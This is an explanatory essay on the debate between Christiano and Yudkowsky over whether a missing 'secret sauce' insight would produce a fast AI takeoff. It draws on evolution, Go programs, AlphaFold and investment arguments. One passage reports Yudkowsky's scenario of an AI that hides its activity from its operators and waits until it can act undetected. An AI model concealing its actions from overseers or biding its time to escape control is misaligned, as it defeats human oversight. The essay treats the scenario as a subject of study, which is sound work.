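# Christiano's objection to the secret-sauce argument for fast AI takeoff

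## The secret-sauce argument for a fast takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The secret-sauce argument holds that AGI depends on a key insight still missing, and that AI will leap in ability once someone finds it. A fast takeoff would follow, in which AI goes suddenly from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about how long the takeoff will last and how much warning it will give. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected the secret-sauce argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", under the heading "Finding the secret sauce".

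"Fast" and "slow" have no settled meaning in this debate. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At the 3 to 4% annual growth he cited in 2021, output doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A slow takeoff passes through a stage in which the economy grows about five times as fast as it does now, and a fast takeoff skips that stage. Christiano expects the stage to last years, so Bostrom would have called his slow takeoff moderate.

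How people should prepare depends on how fast takeoff is. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), explains that in a sudden takeoff the team with the first transformative AI controls the whole process, so the technical details have to be right in advance. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies through a series of new technologies.

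The dispute goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, over whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson held that the vast majority of innovation consists of small gains. In a later remark collected on the wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he wrote that their key dispute was about "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that a capable AGI would need. He used "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes in a few large pieces.

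### The argument in steps

Stated as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence depends on some key component, such as an algorithm, a piece of mental architecture or an insight about training.
2. Systems without that component are far less useful than systems with it, even if they share nearly everything else.
3. The other ingredients, computing power included, may be in place before anyone finds it.
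4. Finding it therefore produces a jump.

A jump is progress on a stated measure that is far larger than the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain.

Yudkowsky gave a concrete example of the premises in September 2021, when he answered "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage and then debated Christiano directly (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He supposed that a human mind is a chimpanzee's perception, imagination, concepts and memory with some capacity for reflection added. Unlike evolution, a developer who put the same pieces together could then build a working brain 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, with some thoughts running 10,000 times as fast. He offered this as one possibility among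 many. He argued more generally that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the intelligence of a system with all 20, and may have almost none of its effect on the world.

The conclusion depends on the premise about the other ingredients, which is easy to overlook. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that people might discover everything important about intelligence early but lack the hardware to run it cheaply. Ability would then rise at the pace of the hardware, without a jump, even though the secret sauce was real. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject an earlier step in the argument. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they deny that any clear capability threshold has particular significance, so adding a missing component could not carry AI across such a threshold.

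### Self-improvement and sheer speed

People often run this argument together with a different one, that AI will improve itself. In that argument, the jump comes from a feedback loop in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and each improved version speeds it up further. Christiano's answer is that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny change in a feedback loop's strength can turn it from weak to explosive, as in a nuclear pile. The self-improvement argument doesn't require a missing insight, and a missing insight could produce a jump even with humans still doing all the research. The two ideas are easy to combine, though. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes the scenario once common among AI safety writers, in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive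 to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power.

Progress can also be rapid without a jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Alexander, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot is much higher than the spot a millimetre away. The article discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The whole takeoff lasts about four years and involves no missing insight.

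Christiano's test can also indicate a fast takeoff when no secret sauce is involved. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might improve steadily but make up so little of the economy that it barely affects output until it is close to transformative. Yudkowsky similarly thinks regulators and bureaucracies will keep useful AI out of most of the economy, so world output will stay on trend until an AI arrives that can ignore them. Determining whether a missing insight produced a takeoff therefore requires examining what AI systems can do, as well as output.

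### Chimpanzees and humans

The best evidence for the argument is that something like a fast takeoff may have happened once already, in human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lines separated a few million years ago, and their brains still share most of their structure, but the human brain is about three times as large and humans went on to build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of our effect on the environment.

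His inference depends on how natural selection works. Selection adds only a few genes at a time, and nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yet the brain that made handaxes and outwitted other humans could also learn those subjects. If a few genes opened so many domains at once, Yudkowsky reasons, they must have added something that all the domains share. The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. It holds about 750 megabytes, much of that junk, so whatever is inborn in human intelligence must fit into less than that.

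All this makes a compact addition plausible but does not show what was added. Between the common ancestor and modern humans, brains grew, older abilities may have improved and new ones may have appeared. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes one careful statement of the case that lists all these changes, but objects that the statement does not identify which helped most. If most of the gain came from brain size, the human example is better evidence for the power of larger computers than for a missing insight.

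Christiano accepts the gap between humans and chimpanzees but disputes its cause. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The traits that help a chimpanzee overlap only partly with those that gave humans their advantage, so simple changes could plausibly have made chimpanzees far better at these things. A skill can also quickly become more or less useful as a species and its surroundings change, so selection may begin to favour a trait that it did not favour before. Selection also acts mostly on individuals and has no foresight, whereas the large benefits of intelligence go to whole groups and distant descendants, and an individual who passes on knowledge gains little from doing so.

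Christiano generalizes from this that evolution moves continuously on the narrow measure it optimizes but can move abruptly on any other. AI developers will be optimizing for usefulness, so the usefulness of AI should improve steadily. A system at the chimpanzee's stage of development would not resemble a chimpanzee, because people would have built it to be useful.

Christiano also uses Bayes' rule to limit how much the comparison with apes can prove. Suppose that, before looking at apes, someone gives probability p to the explanation that evolution was selecting for something else, and that this explanation, if true, makes a gap like the observed one nearly certain. Then the gap had a probability of at least about p even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. A rival theory on which intelligence is special can at most make the gap certain, so observing the gap multiplies the odds on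 that theory by at most about 1/p. If p is 50%, the odds at most double. Yudkowsky disputes the value of p, replying that theories that explain away the few awkward cases on record often do not deserve a high prior.

Christiano grants that small changes to a brain like a chimpanzee's could probably have had very large effects. But he denies that people would fail to find such changes while making progress on everything else, or that AI systems would be nearly useless until the changes were found. His answer leaves the argument's first premise intact but challenges the other two.

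Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because they lack generality, and that the human case shows a small design change can supply it. He thinks that in some parts of the space of possible minds, a slight design change produces "a lump of capability", and that evolution produced one of these lumps without selecting for it. AI's path might differ because developers will be looking for such gains. But Yudkowsky complains that Christiano goes from this possibility to treating a smooth path as the default, without deriving any curve that relates investment to ability. When a commenter likened natural selection to research spending, Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out features that matter for takeoff, such as actors who think ahead.

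Yudkowsky also concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people select for generality directly. He agrees that gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, had already produced a "weirdly shallow" generality. His examples were OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which he judged less deep than a chimpanzee but better than one at a wide range of tasks. So the human case shows that compact, widely general designs exist, but not when developers will reach one or how much AI without such a design will have done by then. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has given good reason to expect the shallower systems to transform the economy first.

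### Would developers do better than evolution?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had examined Christiano's answer the year before, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split it into two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. He put the probability of the first at 50% and the second at 30%, and called the numbers very rough.

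On the claim about animals, Ngo asked why no other species has anything like human language or teaching. He put 45% on the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour such skills. He put 40% on the possibility that culture is of little use to a species until its other mental skills are good enough. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts ten attempts on average, and at 95% it lasts twenty. Because a small gain in accuracy can double how far knowledge travels, the value of culture could rise steeply even if selection directly favoured usefulness. He put the remaining 15% on the possibility that advanced cultural skills are too complex for a species without the other mental skills. Ngo thought the last two explanations both favour quick gains in AI, since an ability might arrive suddenly once its prerequisites were in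 place.

A commenter on Christiano's question about animals, *Are there simple changes to chimps...*, called the answer obvious because humans did evolve, and thought the real issue was whether we should expect people to miss such changes. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope defends Christiano's side differently, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, so training an AI need not repeat it.

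Ngo's lower number, the 30%, is the more damaging one for Christiano. Fields do overlook simple, powerful ideas, he wrote, and AI researchers had themselves dismissed neural networks for years. He doubted that anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. He expected Christiano to answer that jumps have been rare in other technologies, and gave three reasons why AI might differ:

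- **Cheap computing power.** If computing power can stand in for insight, its steady growth smooths progress out. If the two multiply each other, an insight that arrives late lands on much larger machines and produces a larger jump. Ngo's tentative guess was that AI had moved from the smoothing case towards the multiplying one.
- **Opaque systems.** The training process does most of the designing, and researchers understand little of the detail. Their high-level intuitions may therefore miss what makes the systems work.
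- **Imprecise targets.** Developers may want usefulness and be unable to specify it. If they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalise, they are in something like evolution's position after all.

The last of these concerns a central assumption of Christiano's reply, that what developers select for is close to what they want. Christiano argues that a mismatch in a single training run does not carry over to the whole field, because people notice what their systems lack and try something else. Ngo found that plausible for the past but was less sure of it for more general systems. He also offered an argument in Christiano's favour. An animal has to be competent all round to survive, but people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an AI with a serious deficiency can still be economically useful. That usefulness would therefore rise fairly smoothly even if researchers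 had overlooked something major.

Ngo called Christiano's answer "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He added that Christiano's scenario is already much faster than any mainstream view, and that safety researchers would learn more by comparing both men's positions with the mainstream than with each other.

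## Christiano's case for many small improvements

Christiano's objection starts from the history of technology. In "Takeoff speeds" he wrote that he knew of few cases, none of them really good, in which something important had depended on a key insight and then improved suddenly once it was found. When a technology did need such an insight, he argued, people had almost always found it long before they needed it, or had found a weak version and improved it over a long time.

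He thought the same of AI. Past applications had "a relatively small loading on key-insights", meaning that little of their success depended on a few decisive ideas. He considered them the closest analogies to AGI, and saw no reason why AGI should depend on a final insight more than other technologies do, unless one of the other arguments for a fast takeoff succeeds. Someone persuaded by the comparison with chimpanzees, for instance, has a reason to treat intelligence as a special case.

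Christiano stated his objection as a claim about odds. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern and gave three reasons: nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with a gap in between; a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale; and the outcome of a war is very sensitive to the energy of the weapons. He wrote that he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments about AI were anywhere near that strong. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

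Christiano also asked believers in a fast takeoff for their best historical examples. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky offered him fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, several AI systems and, twice, humans and chimpanzees. These examples show that abrupt advances happen, but not how often, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that historical accounts may focus on the more interesting cases. AI Impacts tried to count such advances. It found that, on measures people care about, single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare. It had verified around five but had not finished looking. This count supports Christiano's claim that such jumps are "uncommon", but would not support a claim that they never happen. AI Impacts saw no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but considered the question open.

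### Why progress at the frontier should be smooth

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* explains why a technology can improve smoothly even if its parts do not. Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and still work somewhat without some of them. Each invention may go abruptly from failing to working, but the whole technology becomes more useful gradually. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets came later, followed by rifles.

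Christiano identifies two situations in which a technology can advance suddenly instead of through many small improvements. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, don't work until every piece is in place. In other cases, so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs quickly, which is mostly how he explains the Wright brothers' success. He expects AGI to be too valuable to attract so little effort, so he concludes that AI could jump only if it also doesn't work until every piece is in place. Yudkowsky doubts that investors will recognise the right line of research in time.

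Christiano made a related argument about investment. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform the world, because the investor would have collected six months of enormous profits. A single training run often takes a system from very poor to very good within days, but Christiano thinks this hardly matters for takeoff, because he would compare the finished system with the best one that people could have trained six months before. Yudkowsky answered that the investment argument assumes its conclusion, since half the spending buys roughly half the effect only if no threshold lies between the two systems.

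In 2021 Christiano added a reason why the leading systems in particular should rarely improve suddenly. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a technique such as batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a neural network to make training easier. Christiano agreed that this would happen to individual projects all the time, but said that giant wins are hard to get at the frontier because projects there "have picked the low hanging fruit". The leaders already use the tricks that can help a lagging team a great deal, so they have to find something new.

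By the same reasoning, Christiano expects progress to depend on spending, with neglected technologies improving more easily than ones that have already received a lot of investment. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it had gone well. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment went from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

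This mechanism is good at ruling out jumps from ideas that people already have, but it is weaker against an idea that nobody has had, since a field can use every known trick and still be missing one. For that case Christiano has to rely on the historical record. He also allowed that a newcomer improving faster than the leaders could produce a giant win if its work appeared only once it was far ahead. He thought it more likely that the work would appear while it was still slightly worse than the best existing system.

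An invented example shows how much the argument has to establish. Suppose AI methods become roughly 1,000 times more efficient, so that the same performance needs about a thousandth of the computing power. Seventy-two successive gains of 10% would do it:

$$1.1^{72} \approx 956$$

So would one tenfold gain and 48 gains of 10%:

$$10 \times 1.1^{48} \approx 970$$

The totals are almost the same, but only the history with the tenfold gain contains a jump. A tenfold gain equals about 24 of the small ones, which is four years of progress at once if the field normally makes six small gains a year, or two years if it makes twelve. Even in the history with the jump, small gains account for a factor of about 97 out of 970. Most of a field's progress can therefore come from small steps even if a large one is still ahead. Christiano needs the stronger claim that large steps are rare at the frontier,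 not just that small ones are common.

### When a small step has a large effect

Even if all 72 steps are small, their effects on the world might still be sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rate of improvement stays constant, but somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

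Yudkowsky's remark about a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights applies to precursors, earlier systems that contain most of a later system's technology. He grants that the first transformative AI will have precursors, but not that they must have even 10% of its impact. His example is Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency. He says nobody had launched a currency a year earlier that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

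Bitcoin does show that an almost complete design can be worth very little until someone supplies the missing idea. It is a weaker example of a sudden effect, because cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use in 2010 and took most of the following decade to become a large business, so people had years to watch it develop. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes this as a common pattern, in which the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value and then improves very quickly. He had not checked rigorously how widely the pattern holds.

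That pattern supports Christiano in that the first version is weak, and Yudkowsky in that a strong one follows soon after. Christiano said in 2021 that whether a jump happens depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He expected them to build it somewhat before. He gave the example of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which he called a radically better demonstration than anything earlier but still not useful.

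The nuclear pile, the early form of reactor to which Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI, is a harder case for Christiano. Its behaviour depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After *n* generations, N neutrons become N × *k*ⁿ. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations it has about 45 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. The two values of *k* differ by only 0.2%, but the first reaction dies out and the second grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky remarks that a pile just short of critical did exist about an hour before the first critical one.

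The same arithmetic shows that a physicist could get some warning of the threshold by tracking the total number of neutrons in each chain. Below the threshold, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, before its chain dies out. That total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. Someone who looked only for useful power would see very little until the pile went critical.

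*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* doubts that AI research has such a threshold, because nothing in self-improvement corresponds to the loss of neutrons, and any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense. However, diminishing returns could play a similar part. Progress fizzles out if each improvement makes the next one harder to find by more than it helps the search, and accelerates if it helps by more. Even if there is a threshold of this kind, AI need not cross it suddenly while humans share the work. As AI improves, a breakthrough needs fewer hours of human labour, and by the time it needs 0.001 hours, removing the human altogether makes little difference. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires a stretch in which better AI contributes almost nothing more to research, followed by a system that contributes everything. The article finds no particular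 evidence for such a gap.

Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on how research works. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act. An improvement of a few percentage points could therefore change the AI's behaviour completely. Christiano's case from the history of technology does not cover this well, because crossbows and steam engines could not choose to wait until they were strong enough to win.

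### What Christiano means by a weaker version

Christiano's main reply is that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, only less well. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about these precursors "containing 90% of the technology". He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that slower system would have set off the takeoff.

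This makes the Bitcoin example much less damaging, because an incomplete design that does nothing is not a weaker version in Christiano's sense. But he must also show that something always does the job badly before anything does it well, and the nuclear pile had no such predecessor for the useful job of producing power.

Christiano gave a partial answer in the essay's discussion of universality, the ability to go on learning without a fixed limit. If universality is extremely helpful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. He thought that people could already build universal AIs if they tried, but did not because the results would be very slow. He said the full argument was too complicated to make there and that his case did not depend on it. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal system would be weaker than a human. But he pointed out that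 this does not determine what happens when its developers give it 100 times more computing power. They might need five years to get anywhere interesting, or much less.

### Gradual progress can be very fast

In the reply, Christiano also explains when he expects the acceleration to start. He argues that human researchers improve AI, but AI's own contribution grows faster than theirs. If that contribution rises smoothly, it will roughly equal theirs before overtaking it, at a time when AI still takes something like a year to double in capability. Christiano asked why AI should overtake humans only once it could double in ten seconds. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

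Christiano thought change could still be extremely rapid from that point. He described a sequence in which the field's rate of progress doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more, and again after 3 more. Extending that pattern gives the following sequence.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months elapsed | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 times the start |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 times |
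| 3 | 3 | 21 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 32 times |

The lengths add up to a finite total:

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24 \text{ months}$$

After ten doublings, research would be running 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with about 17 hours left before the 24-month mark. The numbers are only illustrative, and physical limits would stop the sequence at some point, but none of its steps requires a secret sauce.

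Whether the sequence contains a jump depends on which trend an observer expected. Someone who expected every doubling to take 12 months would predict slightly under 4 times the starting speed at 23.25 months, and would be astonished to find 32 times. An observer who had noticed that each doubling took half as long as the last would have predicted 32. AI Impacts says that it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate past progress, and in this case that judgment determines whether there is a jump. Christiano describes self-improving AI as one more step in hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* therefore counts his scenario as both fast and continuous.

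The table tracks research speed, whereas Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output. He expects AI that can produce growth of about 50% a year to arrive years before AI that can produce 100%. In both cases, most of the warning comes early. In the table, half of the 24 months pass before research doubles in speed, so people who wait for more dramatic evidence will have much less time to act on it.

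Christiano named one circumstance in which he would expect a fast takeoff. People might at first be unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do, and later start using it. Because nobody had used the weaker systems for this research, the long early doublings would not have happened, and the takeoff could begin with one of the short ones.

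## AlphaGo and the insights a field can miss

Yudkowsky took his main examples of jumps in AI from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its Go program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of moves. One network suggested promising moves. DeepMind trained it first to imitate strong human players and then through games against versions of itself. The other network estimated who would win from a given position, which helped the search evaluate a line of play without following it to the end of the game.

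AlphaGo combined neural networks, self-play and tree search, which were all familiar already. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo had added very little to existing AI technology but had still broken the trend in Go strength. He argued that anyone could find precursors for its parts, but that those precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of how well programs played. If he is right, a good enough combination of old ideas can produce a jump, so AlphaGo is better evidence for jumps than for a secret sauce.

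Christiano replied that such a jump happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. One person had done most of the work on Zen, a leading Go program before AlphaGo. He expected a well-funded team to move quickly in such a neglected area, and he put the jump at "more like a few years" of ordinary progress. He granted that if AI's work on improving AI progressed as Go did, it would happen extremely fast. But he denied that it would progress that way, because by then a newcomer would face an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

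### Measuring the jump in Go

A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky went through the numbers. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Christiano estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs of 2012 played like a strong amateur, at 4 or 5 dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the old trend, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

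The large departure came afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without any human games, gained roughly eight more stones. (Christiano usually called it AlphaZero, the name of a later version that also plays chess.) He first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, then redid the sum in Elo points. Elo is a rating system in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

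$$\frac{3{,}200}{200} = 16 \text{ years of progress in about 5 years}$$

That is a lead of 11 years. Christiano subtracted at least two for faster hardware during play, and noted that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. His final estimate was still about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts had found that advances of more than about ten years are rare, so the AlphaGo series is nearly an exception, although its progress took several systems and about two years.

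Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the result seem predictable, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had earned their amateur rank under ordinary conditions. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. For chess, he pointed to a Swedish list of computer ratings by year. He thought its last entry covered only the first version of neural-network evaluation, so he could not say how much neural networks had changed the trend.

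A result can fit a trend even if nobody predicted it. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed. He did not remember AI researchers announcing a year earlier that they were about to beat the professionals, and he asked whether Christiano had said so at the time. Christiano could only offer to search his old comments. The first AlphaGo shocked Yudkowsky more than AlphaGo Zero did, although by Christiano's figures the first was closer to the trend. A graph of Go strength would have given some warning in 2015, but hardly anyone was using one to make predictions.

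AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, fits the same pattern with a larger measured gain. In the field's blind test, the best entry in 2016 had a median score of about 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. The first AlphaFold scored a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Yudkowsky thought that people could find a precedent for each of its pieces somewhere in AI, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. Christiano said he did not know how many people had worked on the problem and guessed that the program's value was "pretty small". Its scientific value, at least, proved large, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for Christiano than Go because many academic groups had worked on protein structure for decades.

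### Thin investment inside a large field

Yudkowsky's deeper reply was that "Takeoff speeds" assumed a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could find out but that few yet know. Thiel holds that innovators have to believe in secrets. In a world without them, everyone can see which research leads to AGI and how profitable it will be, and many are already paying for it, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million. He thought the COVID-19 pandemic showed how far the real world is from this, since vaccine factories would have been ready in advance if investors had acted on what people already knew.

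His examples were inventions from poorly funded areas within large fields. The Wright brothers' Flyer made up a tiny part of all spending on transportation. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system. A neglected path to AGI could therefore exist even if total spending on AI is high, because the money may be going to something else.

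Christiano accepted that few people were working on powered flight, but he thought this was because the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered. As it improved, aviation turned into an industry with many competitors. Even the atomic bomb, his biggest exception, came from the United States, which accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending and put a couple of percent of its share into the Manhattan Project.

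When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again in November 2021, Yudkowsky explained how sensible investors could miss the right approach. He imagined someone who breeds cheetahs for speed and is free to copy any other species. The breeder would envy falcons and ignore early humans, whose intelligence made them no faster. Human intelligence produced nothing that could outrun a cheetah until very late, and by then humans had overtaken every other animal. A line of AI research could likewise earn nothing until shortly before it surpassed everything else.

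Christiano thought the cheetah story compared the wrong things. Cheetahs correspond to robots, and he agreed that an early AGI might perform poorly as a robot, but he cared about when AI would start to replace the people who design robots and other AI systems. A mediocre system could already be "spectacularly valuable" for that work, so he expected people to be spending money on it years before the takeoff. Nothing in the cheetah story corresponds to this, since no animal helped natural selection design better animals.

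### EfficientZero as a test

The conversation had begun with a result that Yudkowsky thought might refute Christiano outright. EfficientZero, a program descended from DeepMind's MuZero, learned to play Atari video games well from about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores meant little and wanted to know how much more play the older system would need to catch up. He had supposed it would need ten to a hundred times as much. The paper's first author told him the team had not measured this systematically. Gwern, a writer who follows AI research closely, extended a graph in the paper and estimated about four times as much.

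Christiano found that figure believable, though he suspected the true gain was somewhat larger. He guessed that MuZero was a twofold improvement on the best system of the year before, which was perhaps a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. Successive gains of fourfold, twofold and fourfold did not surprise him. The first two multiply to eightfold in two years. At that pace a fourfold gain takes 16 months, so EfficientZero would have been about four months ahead of the trend. A hundredfold gain would have taken almost four and a half years.

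The details made the result look even more ordinary. A small academic group had held the previous record with a program that predicted what would happen next in a game better than MuZero did. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's tree search, and Christiano thought an academic in the area would have expected the combination to do well. DeepMind, which seemed not to have cared much about this measure before, published similar work almost at once. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view.

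He added two qualifications. Even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so a fair test needs many cases over several years. The size of an improvement also may not match its importance. He now thought the decisive advance might look like a gain of only 20% on existing measures, yet make possible some step that had not worked before. An efficiency graph would not show that jump until somebody used the new method for the new purpose.

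Richard Ngo, who also took part, objected that DeepMind regarded learning from little experience as part of the path to AGI and used Atari games to measure progress. If DeepMind had neglected this problem, he argued, then people aiming at AGI do neglect problems along the way. Christiano answered that mastering an Atari game in two hours mostly means learning to interpret the screen, which resembles neither human learning nor anything with economic value, so a laboratory could reasonably neglect it.

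### The assumption that the field will be crowded

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on the claim that the research leading to world-changing AI would be mainstream. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He ranked areas of AI from least to most worked on: EfficientZero's problem, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to receive far more work than even the last of these, and at least a thousand times as much as EfficientZero's problem had. He also expected people to invest speculatively in any method that might become the most profitable, so the winning method need not be the most profitable already.

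He also said that "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to supply a crucial ingredient for useful robots. One such case would count heavily against his view even if it fell well short of transformative AI.

Christiano made the same point about machine translation. Yudkowsky believed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on it, mostly without exploring new ideas. Christiano asked why an overlooked insight would then have about a 50% chance of producing transformative AI but less than a 10% chance of overturning Google's lead in translation. Yudkowsky was not sure that this was where they disagreed.

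A commenter on the exchange objected that the test depends on how one draws a field's boundary. Flight in general was fairly crowded in 1903 because of balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight was not. After a sudden breakthrough, a defender of Christiano could always say that the new method had been its own uncrowded field. This is a good objection, and the test works only if people fix the boundaries beforehand, for instance by counting who is working on a named application. Christiano replied that he expects the same course of events even if another technology replaces deep learning. He thought that when the stakes are high, people invest in a new approach while it is still worse than the old one. The commenter answered that an AI might become dangerous in the laboratory, long before it was a commercial product.

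Yudkowsky allowed that the path to AGI might not be a secret. It might lie further along a road that investors had already found profitable, or even "squarely in the central direction of the gold rush", though he thought this less likely. He expected sudden and fatal behaviour from AI in either case. He thought spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be slight evidence for Christiano's view over his own, and that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his.

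### A core of intelligence still to be found

Steven Byrnes describes a specific version of the neglected path in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that the human brain, chiefly its cortex, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that language models are a different kind of system. He expects that once a system built on that algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with Go, so most of the work would come before it could do anything that language models cannot. Until then, investors would have little reason to prefer it.

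Critics of the essay argued that Christiano's points do not depend on the kind of AI. They expect a weaker version of the new method to come first, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, and expect developers to combine it with language models. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to find. Someone could explain the basic design of a language model in about 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to reach today's systems. Natural selection also works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful before the rest was in place. One reply was that people copying a finished brain might add the parts in a different order and see nothing work until they added the last one.

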